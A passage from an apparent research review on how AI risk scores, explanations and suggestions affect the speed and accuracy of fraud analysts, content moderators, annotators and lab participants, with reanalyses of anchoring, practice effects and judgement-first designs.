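The most obvious difference between the 2021 and 2022 experiments is the share of fraud, but changing that share in the accuracy calculation does not resolve the conflict between their results. Applying the 2021 recall and false-positive rates to a queue with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of 77.0% without the score and 72.1% with it. Applying the 2022 rates to a queue with 50% fraud gives 65.0% without the score and 68.7% with it. With either mix, the score appears to lower accuracy in 2021 and raise it in 2022.

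The proportion of fraud in the sample could also have affected how the analysts behaved. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud will do badly on a sample that is half fraudulent. The rejection rates support this. The analysts rejected about a quarter of the payments in 2021, when half were fraudulent, and about a fifth in 2022, when 15% were. They apparently reviewed the samples much as they would their normal queue. But they did so with and without the score, so this explains their low recall in 2021 better than it explains why the score made things worse.

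Analysts in 2022 could also escalate payments they were unsure about, whereas in 2021 they had to guess. An analyst who has to guess may lean on the score, even though it is least informative in the review band. Jesus and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the payments are uncertain because they lie close to the decision threshold. This is plausible, but the 2022 payments came from the same band. Counting escalations as correct does not explain the rise in accuracy in 2022, because analysts escalated more often without the score. If escalated payments are left out, accuracy rises from 75.1% without the score to 81.8% with it, a slightly larger gain than the published one.

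Chance is a stronger candidate than either paper suggests. A measure called d-prime helps to show this, because it separates discrimination from a general leaning towards approval. It is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For the 2022 analysts without the score, a recall of 48.6% becomes −0.04 and a false-positive rate of 18.7% becomes −0.89, so d-prime is 0.85. A value of 0 means that an analyst cannot tell fraud from harmless payments at all. A value of 1 means that the typical fraud looks one standard deviation more suspicious to her than the typical harmless payment.

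| Experiment | d′ without the score | d′ with the score | Change | Rough 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.64 | 0.18 | −0.46 | −1.01 to 0.09 |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 1.16 | +0.30 | −0.15 to 0.76 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither experiment alone rules out that the analysts' ability to tell fraud from legitimate cases stayed the same, though it may have fallen in 2021 and risen in 2022. The two changes differ from each other by slightly more than chance would usually produce, but even that is doubtful because the intervals treat every decision as independent, when three people made all of them.

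The calculation has other weaknesses. It assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for fraudulent and harmless payments. It pools three analysts who may use different thresholds, which usually understates each analyst's d-prime. The 2022 rates also count every escalation as correct. Without the escalated payments, d-prime rises from 0.75 to 1.09, so this problem does not affect the direction of the result.

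The 2022 evidence that the score helped analysts tell fraud from harmless payments depends on just nine frauds. If the analysts had only become more reluctant to reject payments, with d-prime still at 0.85, the drop in false positives to 12% would have lowered recall to about 37%, or 28 of the 75 frauds. They caught 37 frauds, nine more than that.

The lower accuracy with the score alone in 2021 may be due to chance. The analysts also saw the score in the three conditions with explanations, which together contain about 900 reviews. Their d-prime in those conditions was between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the 0.64 they achieved without the score. Either the explanations offset the score's harm, or the analysts happened to do unusually badly on the 200 reviews with the score alone. Chance is more likely, because explanations did not improve accuracy in 2022.

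Neither paper separates cases in which the score was right from those in which it was wrong, or gives separate times for correct decisions and errors. Those figures could show whether the score gave analysts a useful head start or anchored their judgment. Martin and colleagues come closest by checking, in the conditions with explanations, how well the score predicted the analysts' decisions. They found areas under the curve of 0.70 to 0.73. Roughly, if one picks a payment that an analyst treated as fraudulent and one that she did not, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time. But the paper has no comparison with analysts who never saw the score, who might have agreed with it almost as often because they read much of the same information.

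### Practice as a rival explanation

In both experiments, the analysts worked without the score first and with it second. Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that the analysts could adapt gradually as more information appeared. Amarasinghe and colleagues had too few analysts to assign some to each condition, so they randomised the payments instead. Randomising the payments keeps the samples comparable, but analysts could still get quicker with practice.

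The 2022 analysts had already taken part in the 2021 experiment. Without the score, they took 59.5 seconds per payment in 2021 and, excluding the escalation penalty, about 44 seconds in 2022. This 15-second drop was unrelated to the score, yet it is as large as the whole saving that Jesus and colleagues attribute to the score. Practice is one possible reason. The analysts could also escalate difficult payments in 2022 instead of spending time on them, and they had far less fraud to deal with.

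The analysts' standards seem to have drifted too. In 2022 they rejected 22% of payments in the first stage, 17% in the second and between 12% and 16% in the conditions that followed. The false-positive rate fell from 18.7% to 12.0% and then stayed between 8.0% and 12.1%. The fall that coincided with the introduction of the score could be the start of a gradual shift towards approval that would have happened anyway. The analysts had no feedback during the experiment, so they could not have learned from their mistakes to approve more payments, but they may have relaxed after seeing many that appeared harmless.

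A study of crime analysts has the same difficulty. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes analysts who used a tool that ranks offences by how likely the same person is to have committed them. They spent less time studying the offenders' behaviour in the second session than in the first. The researchers attribute the drop partly to growing familiarity with the tool and partly to a simpler case, but their design cannot separate the two effects.

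Practice cannot explain all the results of the fraud experiments. In the second stage of the 2021 experiment, the analysts' measured accuracy fell, although practice should have improved it. In 2022, the analysts slowed down when they were shown explanations, even though they had more practice than ever.

### Explanations of the score

Each explanation listed the six features of the payment that contributed most to the score, such as a suspicious address. Features that pushed the score towards fraud appeared in red, and those that pushed it away appeared in green. Both teams tested three common ways of calculating the contributions. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a payment, measures how the score changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the score among the features according to a rule from game theory. TreeInterpreter follows the payment through each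 decision tree and records how each split changes the prediction.

The explanation methods often list different features for the same payment. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the features they listed, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features and included the same feature in nearly 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly.

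In 2021 the analysts took 43.0 seconds with TreeInterpreter, 45.7 with SHAP and 50.3 with LIME. None of these differed significantly from the 44.6 seconds they took with the score alone.

In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed details that could not matter, such as whether the amount contained a 4 or which second of the minute the payment arrived. If real explanations help because of what they contain, they should do better than the placebos. The last column of the table below shows results without the escalation penalty.

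| What the analysts saw | Regret | Recall | Escalated | Reported time (seconds) | Time without the penalty (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
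| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The explanations made the analysts slower and did not improve their decisions. The reported slowdown was significant for SHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Regret did not differ significantly between any explanation and the score alone, and the real explanations were no better than the placebos.

The analysts' reported times were shorter with random features than with SHAP, but the whole difference comes from escalations. Without the escalation penalty, the times are 48 seconds for SHAP and 49 for random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations, since SHAP came first and the placebos last. The times without the penalty do not support this. The analysts seem to have kept reading the explanations until the end, or at least to have lost about as much time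 to them.

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different ways of using the explanations. One used them as pointers to data worth checking. Another ignored them when they made no sense and found that this saved time. The third read each one carefully and checked it against the payment details. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts would skip some of this checking in normal work, which would make the measured slowdown too large. One analyst also said the experiment was much less stressful than the real queue because there were fewer payments to review in the time available.

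The analysts asked to see how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments and whether it fitted the team's past decisions. One suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. That would save time without changing how anyone weighs the evidence, because part of the time spent on each decision goes to finding information.

### Simulating the analysts

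To test explanations more cheaply, Martin and colleagues replaced the analysts with random forests. They trained each forest to detect fraud from what an analyst would have seen: the payment, the score and, in three of the four versions, one kind of explanation. Each forest learned from 1,000 payments and then judged the 500 that the real analysts had reviewed in the matching condition. None of the three kinds of explanation gave a significant improvement over the version without one, which agrees with the 2022 experiment.

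The paper also reports how well the score would have done without an analyst. On the payments that analysts reviewed with the score alone, the model's own decisions gave a regret of 13.3%, compared with 9.2% for the analysts. (Amarasinghe and colleagues had reported 8.9%. Martin and colleagues think a difference in data processing may explain the gap.) The analysts also had lower regret than the model in all three conditions with explanations, though the difference was very small with TreeInterpreter. The intervals overlap throughout. The analysts were probably adding something to the score instead of copying it. However, they had a regret of 9.5% on a different sample without seeing the score, so these figures do not show that it improved their decisions.

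Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that regret barely changed because the model and the analysts pick up the same signals. If so, the score would save time by summarizing information that the analysts would have read anyway.

The simulated analysts' results give some reason to doubt that the signals are the same. Across the three conditions with explanations, the simulated analysts flagged 145 payments that the real analysts had approved. Of those, 54 (37%) were fraudulent, well above the 21% at which rejecting a payment becomes cheaper than approving it. The information on the screen therefore contained evidence of fraud that the real analysts did not notice or did not weigh heavily enough. The researchers chose the type of model by its results on the same payments, which may make the simulated analysts look more accurate than they are, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

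Martin and colleagues also tested simulated analysts with the payment details removed, leaving only the score and six explained features. The simulated analysts did almost as well with TreeInterpreter (a regret of 7.2% instead of 7.1%) and a little worse with SHAP (9.7% instead of 8.1%). With LIME, regret rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. The researchers propose this screen as a possible way to save reviewing time, but nobody has timed real analysts using it. The simulation, which was trained on recorded features, also cannot be used to measure what a person would lose by not seeing the rest of the case. In interviews, the analysts said they consider all of a payment's features about equally important when it looks legitimate, which is a reason not to hide most of them.

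### Financial-crime studies from 2025 and 2026

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have timed fraud or money-laundering analysts on comparable cases with and without a risk score. In recent papers, several parts of the process usually change at once.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds accounts used to move stolen money, ranks them and writes a short explanation of why each looks suspicious. Three full-time analysts used it for a month. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. The analysts said the explanations reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. But the new system also selected different accounts for review, and the developers did not report decision times with and without the score, so the results do not show how seeing a score affected the analysts'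 judgement.

People who plan review operations therefore still have to guess how accurate reviewers are. *PixSim*, the payment-fraud simulator, assumes that analysts wrongly reject 3% of legitimate payments and catch between 50% and 85% of fraudulent ones, depending on the type of fraud. In 2022, the merchant's analysts wrongly rejected 12% to 19% of legitimate payments and caught about half the fraud. The simulator covers instant bank payments, so the figures are not directly comparable, but its 3% false-alarm rate looks optimistic.

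*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), though outside financial crime, used a design that the fraud experiments lacked. It randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups and asked each analyst to sort 25 emails. One group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The second saw them in an order set by an AI system's verdicts, but did not see the verdicts. The third saw the same order along with each verdict, a brief reason for it and information about the system's accuracy. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of seeing the AI's verdicts and the accompanying information from the effect of a better-ordered queue. Each analyst worked in only one condition, so practice cannot favour any one condition.

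## Experiments with content moderators and annotators

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, usually within seconds. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations made 25 professional moderators at Snapchat faster. The experiment is the closest equivalent in moderation to the fraud studies and, unlike them, varied the order of the displays. However, the moderators saw labels and highlighted words, with no numeric risk score.

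### Tagged words at Snapchat

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three displays. The first display showed the post alone. The second added the rule that the post supposedly broke. The third tagged the harmful words and named their role, such as the target or a dehumanising comparison. The researchers randomised the order of the displays and rotated three sets of posts through them so that no moderator saw a post twice.

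Showing the rule changed the average time by only 0.02 seconds. Tagging the words saved 1.34 seconds out of about 18, or 7.4% (95% interval roughly 0.7 to 2.0 seconds, p < 0.001). *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. At that rate, the tags would save each moderator 13 to 18 minutes a day, if they worked as well on images and video as on text.

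The moderators' survey answers may explain why only the tags helped. None of the moderators was new to the job. Only 8% consistently took the rule into account, whereas 60% consistently used the tags. They stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context.

The time saved varied widely between moderators. Nine became significantly faster with the tags, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had started with the tagged display. Among the 16 who saw the tags later, seven became faster and none slower. Calabrese and colleagues think the moderators needed time to get used to the posts, which about half of them found different from their normal work. This effect should mostly cancel out in the average because each display came first about equally often. But the regression assumes that tags save everyone the same number of seconds, so the interval is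 probably too narrow as a forecast for another team.

The best model available for producing such tags scored only 53% on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 100%. The researchers therefore used tags made by people and planted errors in them. In every 100 posts, 80 were hateful and had a correct explanation, 10 were hateful and had a wrong one, and 10 broke no rule but had an explanation for a supposed violation. Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on posts where the explanation was wrong.

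This result makes it less likely that moderators saved time through a head start or by checking less, since either would have led them to judge more harmless posts hateful. The tags more likely helped them find the important words sooner. Only the harmless posts can test these explanations, because a moderator who trusts a wrong explanation of a hateful post still reaches the right verdict. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts in each display, which gives 2,000 decisions per display. If those decisions were independent, a change of about three percentage points would have been significant, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

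The mix of posts is a more serious limitation. Every explanation indicated a violation, and 90% of the posts were violations, so a moderator who agreed with every explanation would have been 90% accurate. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Real queues can contain far fewer violations. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a queue of user reports at Google in which raters found about 90% of the reported content harmless, so explanations that always indicated a violation would be wrong most of the time.

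Google reports that its own pilot in that queue found no significant change in review time when a language model highlighted keywords for raters who had volunteered for the feature. The pilot compared more than 500 items from two weeks with highlights to a similar number from the two weeks before. This sample is too small to contradict the Snapchat result. If review times varied as much as they did at Snapchat, only a saving of at least about four seconds would have been significant.

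### Intent tags, model probabilities and softened text

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested tags and model probabilities on 100 people recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The paper calls them moderators but does not report that they did the job professionally. Each person judged about 63 posts. Intent tags marked words that expressed a threat, an insult or another hostile purpose, and group tags marked words that referred to a social group. One display showed a model probability, so this study is the closest of these experiments to a test of a risk score. Each aid also had a random version.

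| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 |
| Model's probability | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 |

(The paper's text gives about 30 seconds for group tags, which conflicts with its own table.)

People were fastest with no aid. This may be partly because people who saw an aid also had to rate it. Comparing each aid with its random version avoids that problem. People who saw real intent tags were five seconds faster and 13 points more accurate than people who saw random ones. Better evidence would be expected to have this effect, although random tags may also have slowed people by distracting them.

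The evidence that showing the model's probability helps is much weaker. Accuracy was four points higher with the probability than with the post alone, but with roughly 900 decisions per display, a gain of that size could be chance. Participants also rated the model as about equally certain whether the probabilities were real or random (3.08 and 3.12 out of 5), so they apparently could not tell the two apart.

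The posts were also easier to judge than those in a typical review band. Five senior moderators chose them, and Carvallo and colleagues kept only posts on which at least four of the five agreed.

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool meant to protect moderators from distress. It hides the target of an insult, rewrites offensive phrases in milder words, or does both, and lets the moderator click to see the original. Each of the 80 participants judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Eleven participants had some experience of moderating, mostly in online communities.

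The control group and the group with hidden targets each took 18.1 minutes. The group with milder wording took 26.1 minutes, and the group with the full tool took 25.2. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups, with no significant differences. So changing how a case reads can add about 40% to the time without measurably changing accuracy. The experiment cannot show whether highlighting helps, because the control group also saw the targets highlighted and the offensive words underlined.

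Park and colleagues also report slightly higher recall with the full tool (71%) than in the control group (62%), but that difference was not significant either. Because half the comments were hateful, the published averages imply that the false-positive rate rose too, from about 4% to 13%. Participants with the full tool deleted more comments but were no better at distinguishing hateful comments from the rest.

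### Wrong explanations and wrong suggestions

The Snapchat moderators seem to have resisted wrong explanations, but people without their experience often do not. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 online workers to rate how hateful 100 tweets were, from 1 to 5. Some saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early large language model, arguing that the tweet was hateful, and others saw one arguing that it was not.

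Tweets labelled harmless in the original dataset had an average rating of 3.16 without an argument from GPT-3, 3.64 with an argument that they were hateful, and 2.73 with an argument that they were not. For tweets labelled hateful, an argument that they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. The paper reports no decision times, so it cannot show whether the arguments also made people faster.

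Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when its majority label differed from the majority label given by people who had seen no explanation. However, each majority label came from three people, and a different three might have labeled some of these tweets differently even without explanations. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of the explanations' influence than the 20% figure.

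European law requires platforms to let people report illegal posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people who make these reports. They asked 450 members of the public in Germany to choose the criminal provision that a post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Each person with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

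When the AI was wrong, 46% of people shown a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those shown arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, 87% of the single-suggestion group and 82% of the other group chose correctly, which was not a significant difference. The single-suggestion group was faster when the AI was right, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236, but the statistical evidence for this difference is borderline.

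The faster display, a single suggestion, gains 4.7 points of accuracy when the AI is right and loses 28 when it is wrong, so it is also the more accurate display only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Few models are that accurate on the uncertain cases that platforms send to people. Among wrong suggestions, those that were nearly right reduced accuracy the most and irrelevant ones the least.

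*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to testing a review band, because it measured fact-checkers' accuracy only on items where the model's confidence was at most 0.62. Raters who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on items the model got wrong. Showing raters a debate between two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that ratings barely moved when people saw arguments for both answers. But reading both sides takes time, and in Wang's study 69 of the 300 people shown the longest pair of explanations did not scroll to the end.

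### Labels that move without a gain in speed

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which suggestions from a language model did not make annotators faster, although the researchers had predicted they would. The 410 online workers read excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines, or about life in Boston, and chose which themes applied to each. Some worked alone, and others saw the model's suggested labels.

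On the health conversations, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 seconds when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text, and 66 seconds when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. Workers with suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time. They chose the suggested labels far more often than unaided workers did. Of the labels GPT-4 proposed, 40% were chosen by a majority of workers who couldn't see the suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when workers could see them.

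The workers took at least as long as the control group and failed simple comprehension checks no more often, so reading less does not obviously explain the shift. They may have read the excerpts but still anchored on the suggestions. They may also have noticed themes they would otherwise have missed, since themes are easy to miss with 20 labels to consider. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because more than one answer can be reasonable for the same excerpt.

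*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anoki, though there each review took longer. Anoki generates short video adverts from online shops' product pages, and its reviewers check each scene for mistakes in how the product looks. The figures are self-reported and come from a handful of the company's own reviewers.

On the same 60 adverts, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see AI checkers' findings, and in 26% when they could not. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without. Reviewers had to accept or reject every finding before they could submit a review, which added work. Extra time does not seem to explain the extra marks, because reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes on a review without findings still marked only 35% of scenes.

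The reviewers' added marks may be real defects or false alarms, and Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how many are correct. The reviewers accepted 75% of the product checker's flags, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The reviewed adverts probably contained more defects than that set, so both percentages can be accurate.

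One reviewer's results also show that people can speed up by checking less even without AI. When this reviewer worked without the AI findings, their median time fell from 4.4 minutes on the first 20 adverts to 1.5 on the last 20, and the share of scenes they marked as wrong fell from 25% to 12%. With the findings visible, that share had stayed between 50% and 61% on the same adverts. The AI findings would therefore appear to slow people down far more if a company used the last 20 unaided reviews as its baseline instead of the first 20.

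AI assistance can improve both speed and accuracy when reviewers can easily check it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review court documents against a list of requirements. With the assistant, reviewers took 25.9% less time and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. It cited the relevant passages, so reviewers could quickly check whether they supported its answers. Someone deciding whether a comment expresses "mistrust" can't check an answer this way.

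### When moderators' decisions count as the truth

Moderation has no event comparable to a chargeback, which can eventually reveal that an approved payment was fraudulent. Calabrese and colleagues point out that platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the truth, and that a user who appeals gets another moderator's decision. In the Snapchat experiment, the researchers instead compared professionals' decisions with labels based on crowdsourced annotations. A moderator who scored 73% may have made many mistakes, or may have understood the policy better than the annotators did.

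Measuring a model's accuracy against moderators' decisions becomes even less reliable when the moderators see the model's labels before they decide. Suppose moderators who haven't seen the labels agree with the model on 800 of 1,000 posts. After seeing the labels, they switch to the model's answer on 100 of the 200 disputed posts. If the platform counts the moderators' decisions as correct, the model's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, although the model hasn't changed.

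The decisions improved only if the model was right about more than half of those 100 posts. If it was right about 30, the moderators corrected 30 errors and introduced 70, so their true accuracy fell by four percentage points. The platform's records would show only that agreement had risen. If reviews had also become faster, managers could easily mistake anchoring for a gain in efficiency.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with real labels. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with those of unaided workers, and the same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The shift would also have changed a researcher's conclusions from the conversations. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people said they had based vaccine decisions on data, while workers with text suggestions found 19.

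Agreement between reviewers is also an unreliable measure of quality, because a suggestion they all see can push them the same way. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, five unaided workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's proposed labels, compared with 38% when the suggested labels were highlighted in advance. At Anoki, when more than one reviewer saw a scene with AI findings on screen, only one reviewer marked the problem in 90% of the cases the product checker had missed, compared with 12% of the cases it had flagged. The flags may have helped reviewers see real defects, or persuaded them all to make the same mistake.

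Labels made without a model's help are needed to tell whether annotators who move towards its answer are correcting a mistake or deferring to the model. In the annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people record their own judgement before they see a language model's answer, and an expert later reviews the disagreements. The model caught some examples that annotators had overlooked, so moving towards its answer is sometimes a correction. This order gives the project independent labels, but the model's answer comes too late to save time on the first judgement.

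## Laboratory experiments with wrong, delayed or time-limited advice

In a working queue, nobody knows what a reviewer would have decided without the score. Laboratory researchers can find out, because they choose the cases, know the right answers and control the advice. They give people wrong advice on purpose, ask for a judgement before the advice appears, or change how long people have to decide.

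Researchers can use wrong advice to measure how much people rely on a score when it misleads them. Suppose two groups of analysts review the same harmless payment, which the model scores at 610, and only one group sees the score. Any extra rejections in that group come from the score. They count as anchoring only if they exceed what the score's accuracy justifies, so researchers also need to know how accurate the advice is and how well people do without it.

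If an analyst records her decision before seeing the score, that decision cannot be anchored on the score. Researchers can then measure how much she changes her decision after seeing the score, and compare her final decision with that of someone who saw the score from the start. But people tend to stick with decisions they have already made, so showing the score second can lead them to rely on it too little instead of too much.

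Experiments can test for reduced deliberation by changing how much time people have. Extra time should prevent some errors if people follow wrong scores because they stop reading too soon, but it should make little difference if they read everything and still give the score too much weight.

### Wrong advice

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Those without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple model was right on 87% of the same reviews. Participants who saw the model's answers were right 61.9% of the time, and 74.6% if they were also told how accurate it was.

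Another display showed the verdict and shaded the words that influenced the model most. Participants followed 78.7% of these verdicts and judged 72.5% of the reviews correctly. If they followed a share r of the right verdicts and a share w of the wrong ones, then

0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787

0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725

People followed about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. In all five displays that included a verdict, they followed right verdicts more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

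These participants relied on the model too little, even though they followed three-quarters of its wrong verdicts. Their own judgement was worth almost nothing, so they would have done best by following every verdict. They would then have been right 87% of the time and wrong in every case with a wrong score.

Lai and Tan found better evidence that people weigh advice badly in a further test, which changed only the accuracy claimed for the model. People told it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, still did significantly better than people who saw no accuracy figure, because they followed the model more. When the message added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10% less, and their performance no longer differed significantly from that of people who saw no figure. Many participants apparently did not understand what the percentage meant.

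Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used numeric risk scores, as review queues do. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and another 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant assessed 40 people, giving estimates in steps of 10 percentage points.

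The researchers scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% estimate of default risk therefore scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| Way of estimating | Average grade, defendants | Average grade, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
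| Own estimate first, then the risk score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score, with the true outcome shown after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Risk score alone, without a person | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row is calculated from the share of defendants who broke the terms of their release (32.3%) and the share of borrowers who defaulted (26%). The risk score improved people's estimates, but those who saw it with the case still did slightly worse than someone who answered 30% for every case.

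Green and Chen also checked whether people relied more on the risk score when its predictions were better. They tested five displays in each of the two tasks, giving ten comparisons. People relied more on the better predictions in one comparison and less on them in three, and the other six showed no significant relationship. Green and Chen conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the tool's performance.

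Participants had little chance of noticing when a score was wrong. In the loan task they saw the same seven facts that the model used, so they had almost nothing that could reveal that a particular score would turn out badly. A single outcome is also weak evidence of an estimate's quality. If 30% of a group of borrowers default, an estimate of 30% is exactly right for the group but is still graded as poor for the three in ten who default. A reviewer who has evidence that the model lacks is better placed to notice when its score is wrong.

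### Judgement before advice

In Green and Chen's experiment, asking participants for an estimate before showing them the risk score produced the best results, but the improvement over showing the score with the case was only 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for borrowers.

Most of the gain over working without a score came before participants saw the score for the case they were judging. Their first estimates averaged 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for borrowers, well above the 0.750 and 0.757 of people who never saw a score. They had learned something from the scores on earlier cases, perhaps only which estimates were reasonable.

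Asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the score also made them treat black and white defendants more evenly. When participants saw the score with the case, and it was higher than unaided people's average estimate, they moved 50% of the way towards it for black defendants and 12% of the way for white ones. This gap of 38 percentage points fell to 7 when they gave their own estimate first.

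In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. One required participants to make their own judgement before seeing the advice, one delayed the advice by 30 seconds, and one showed it only on request. The 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. The advice came from a simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the meals and overlooked that ingredient on the rest.

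| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw it at once got 8% of meals right, compared with 49% for people without the AI. The three forcing designs recovered almost half of this loss, with no significant differences among them. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed right advice less often. The averages imply that they accepted about 72% of right advice when it appeared at once and 67% with the forcing designs. On these figures, forcing people to think improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The AI could easily be wrong that often in a review band, but the margins of error make the threshold very rough.

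Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also tended to trust and like a design less if it helped them perform better when the advice was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance or trust.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red flag wherever it was at least 60%. The other eight saw this information only after recording their own diagnoses.

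The judgement-first group then changed only 70 of its 10,560 decisions, about 5% of those where it had disagreed with the AI. Its final decisions were therefore nearly the same as unaided ones. They were 90% accurate, compared with 91% for the group that saw the advice first and 94% for the AI alone. The advice-first group agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, slightly more than the judgement-first group's 89%.

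The flags provide an unusually direct test for anchoring. An AI confidence of 61% is hardly stronger evidence than 59%, so radiologists should treat the two almost alike. In the advice-first group, radiologists marked 20% of findings as present when the AI's confidence was just under 60%, and 48% when it was just over. In the judgement-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. Some of the jump must come from the X-rays themselves, since it also appears in the judgement-first group, who decided before seeing any flags. But the jump was 13 points larger in the advice-first group, which the small difference in confidence cannot justify.

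Fogliato and colleagues expected the judgement-first design to be slower, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. With so few radiologists, a slowdown of more than a minute could have gone undetected. The advice-first group was more likely to say that the AI made them faster, so reviewers' impressions may be a poor guide to how much time they save.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured time more precisely. Its 159 online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine earned 1 point, a second-best one that also worked earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In half of the blocks, participants saw a countdown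 with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| Display | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
| Judgement first, no timer | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |
| No AI, timer | 0.59 | 41 | – |
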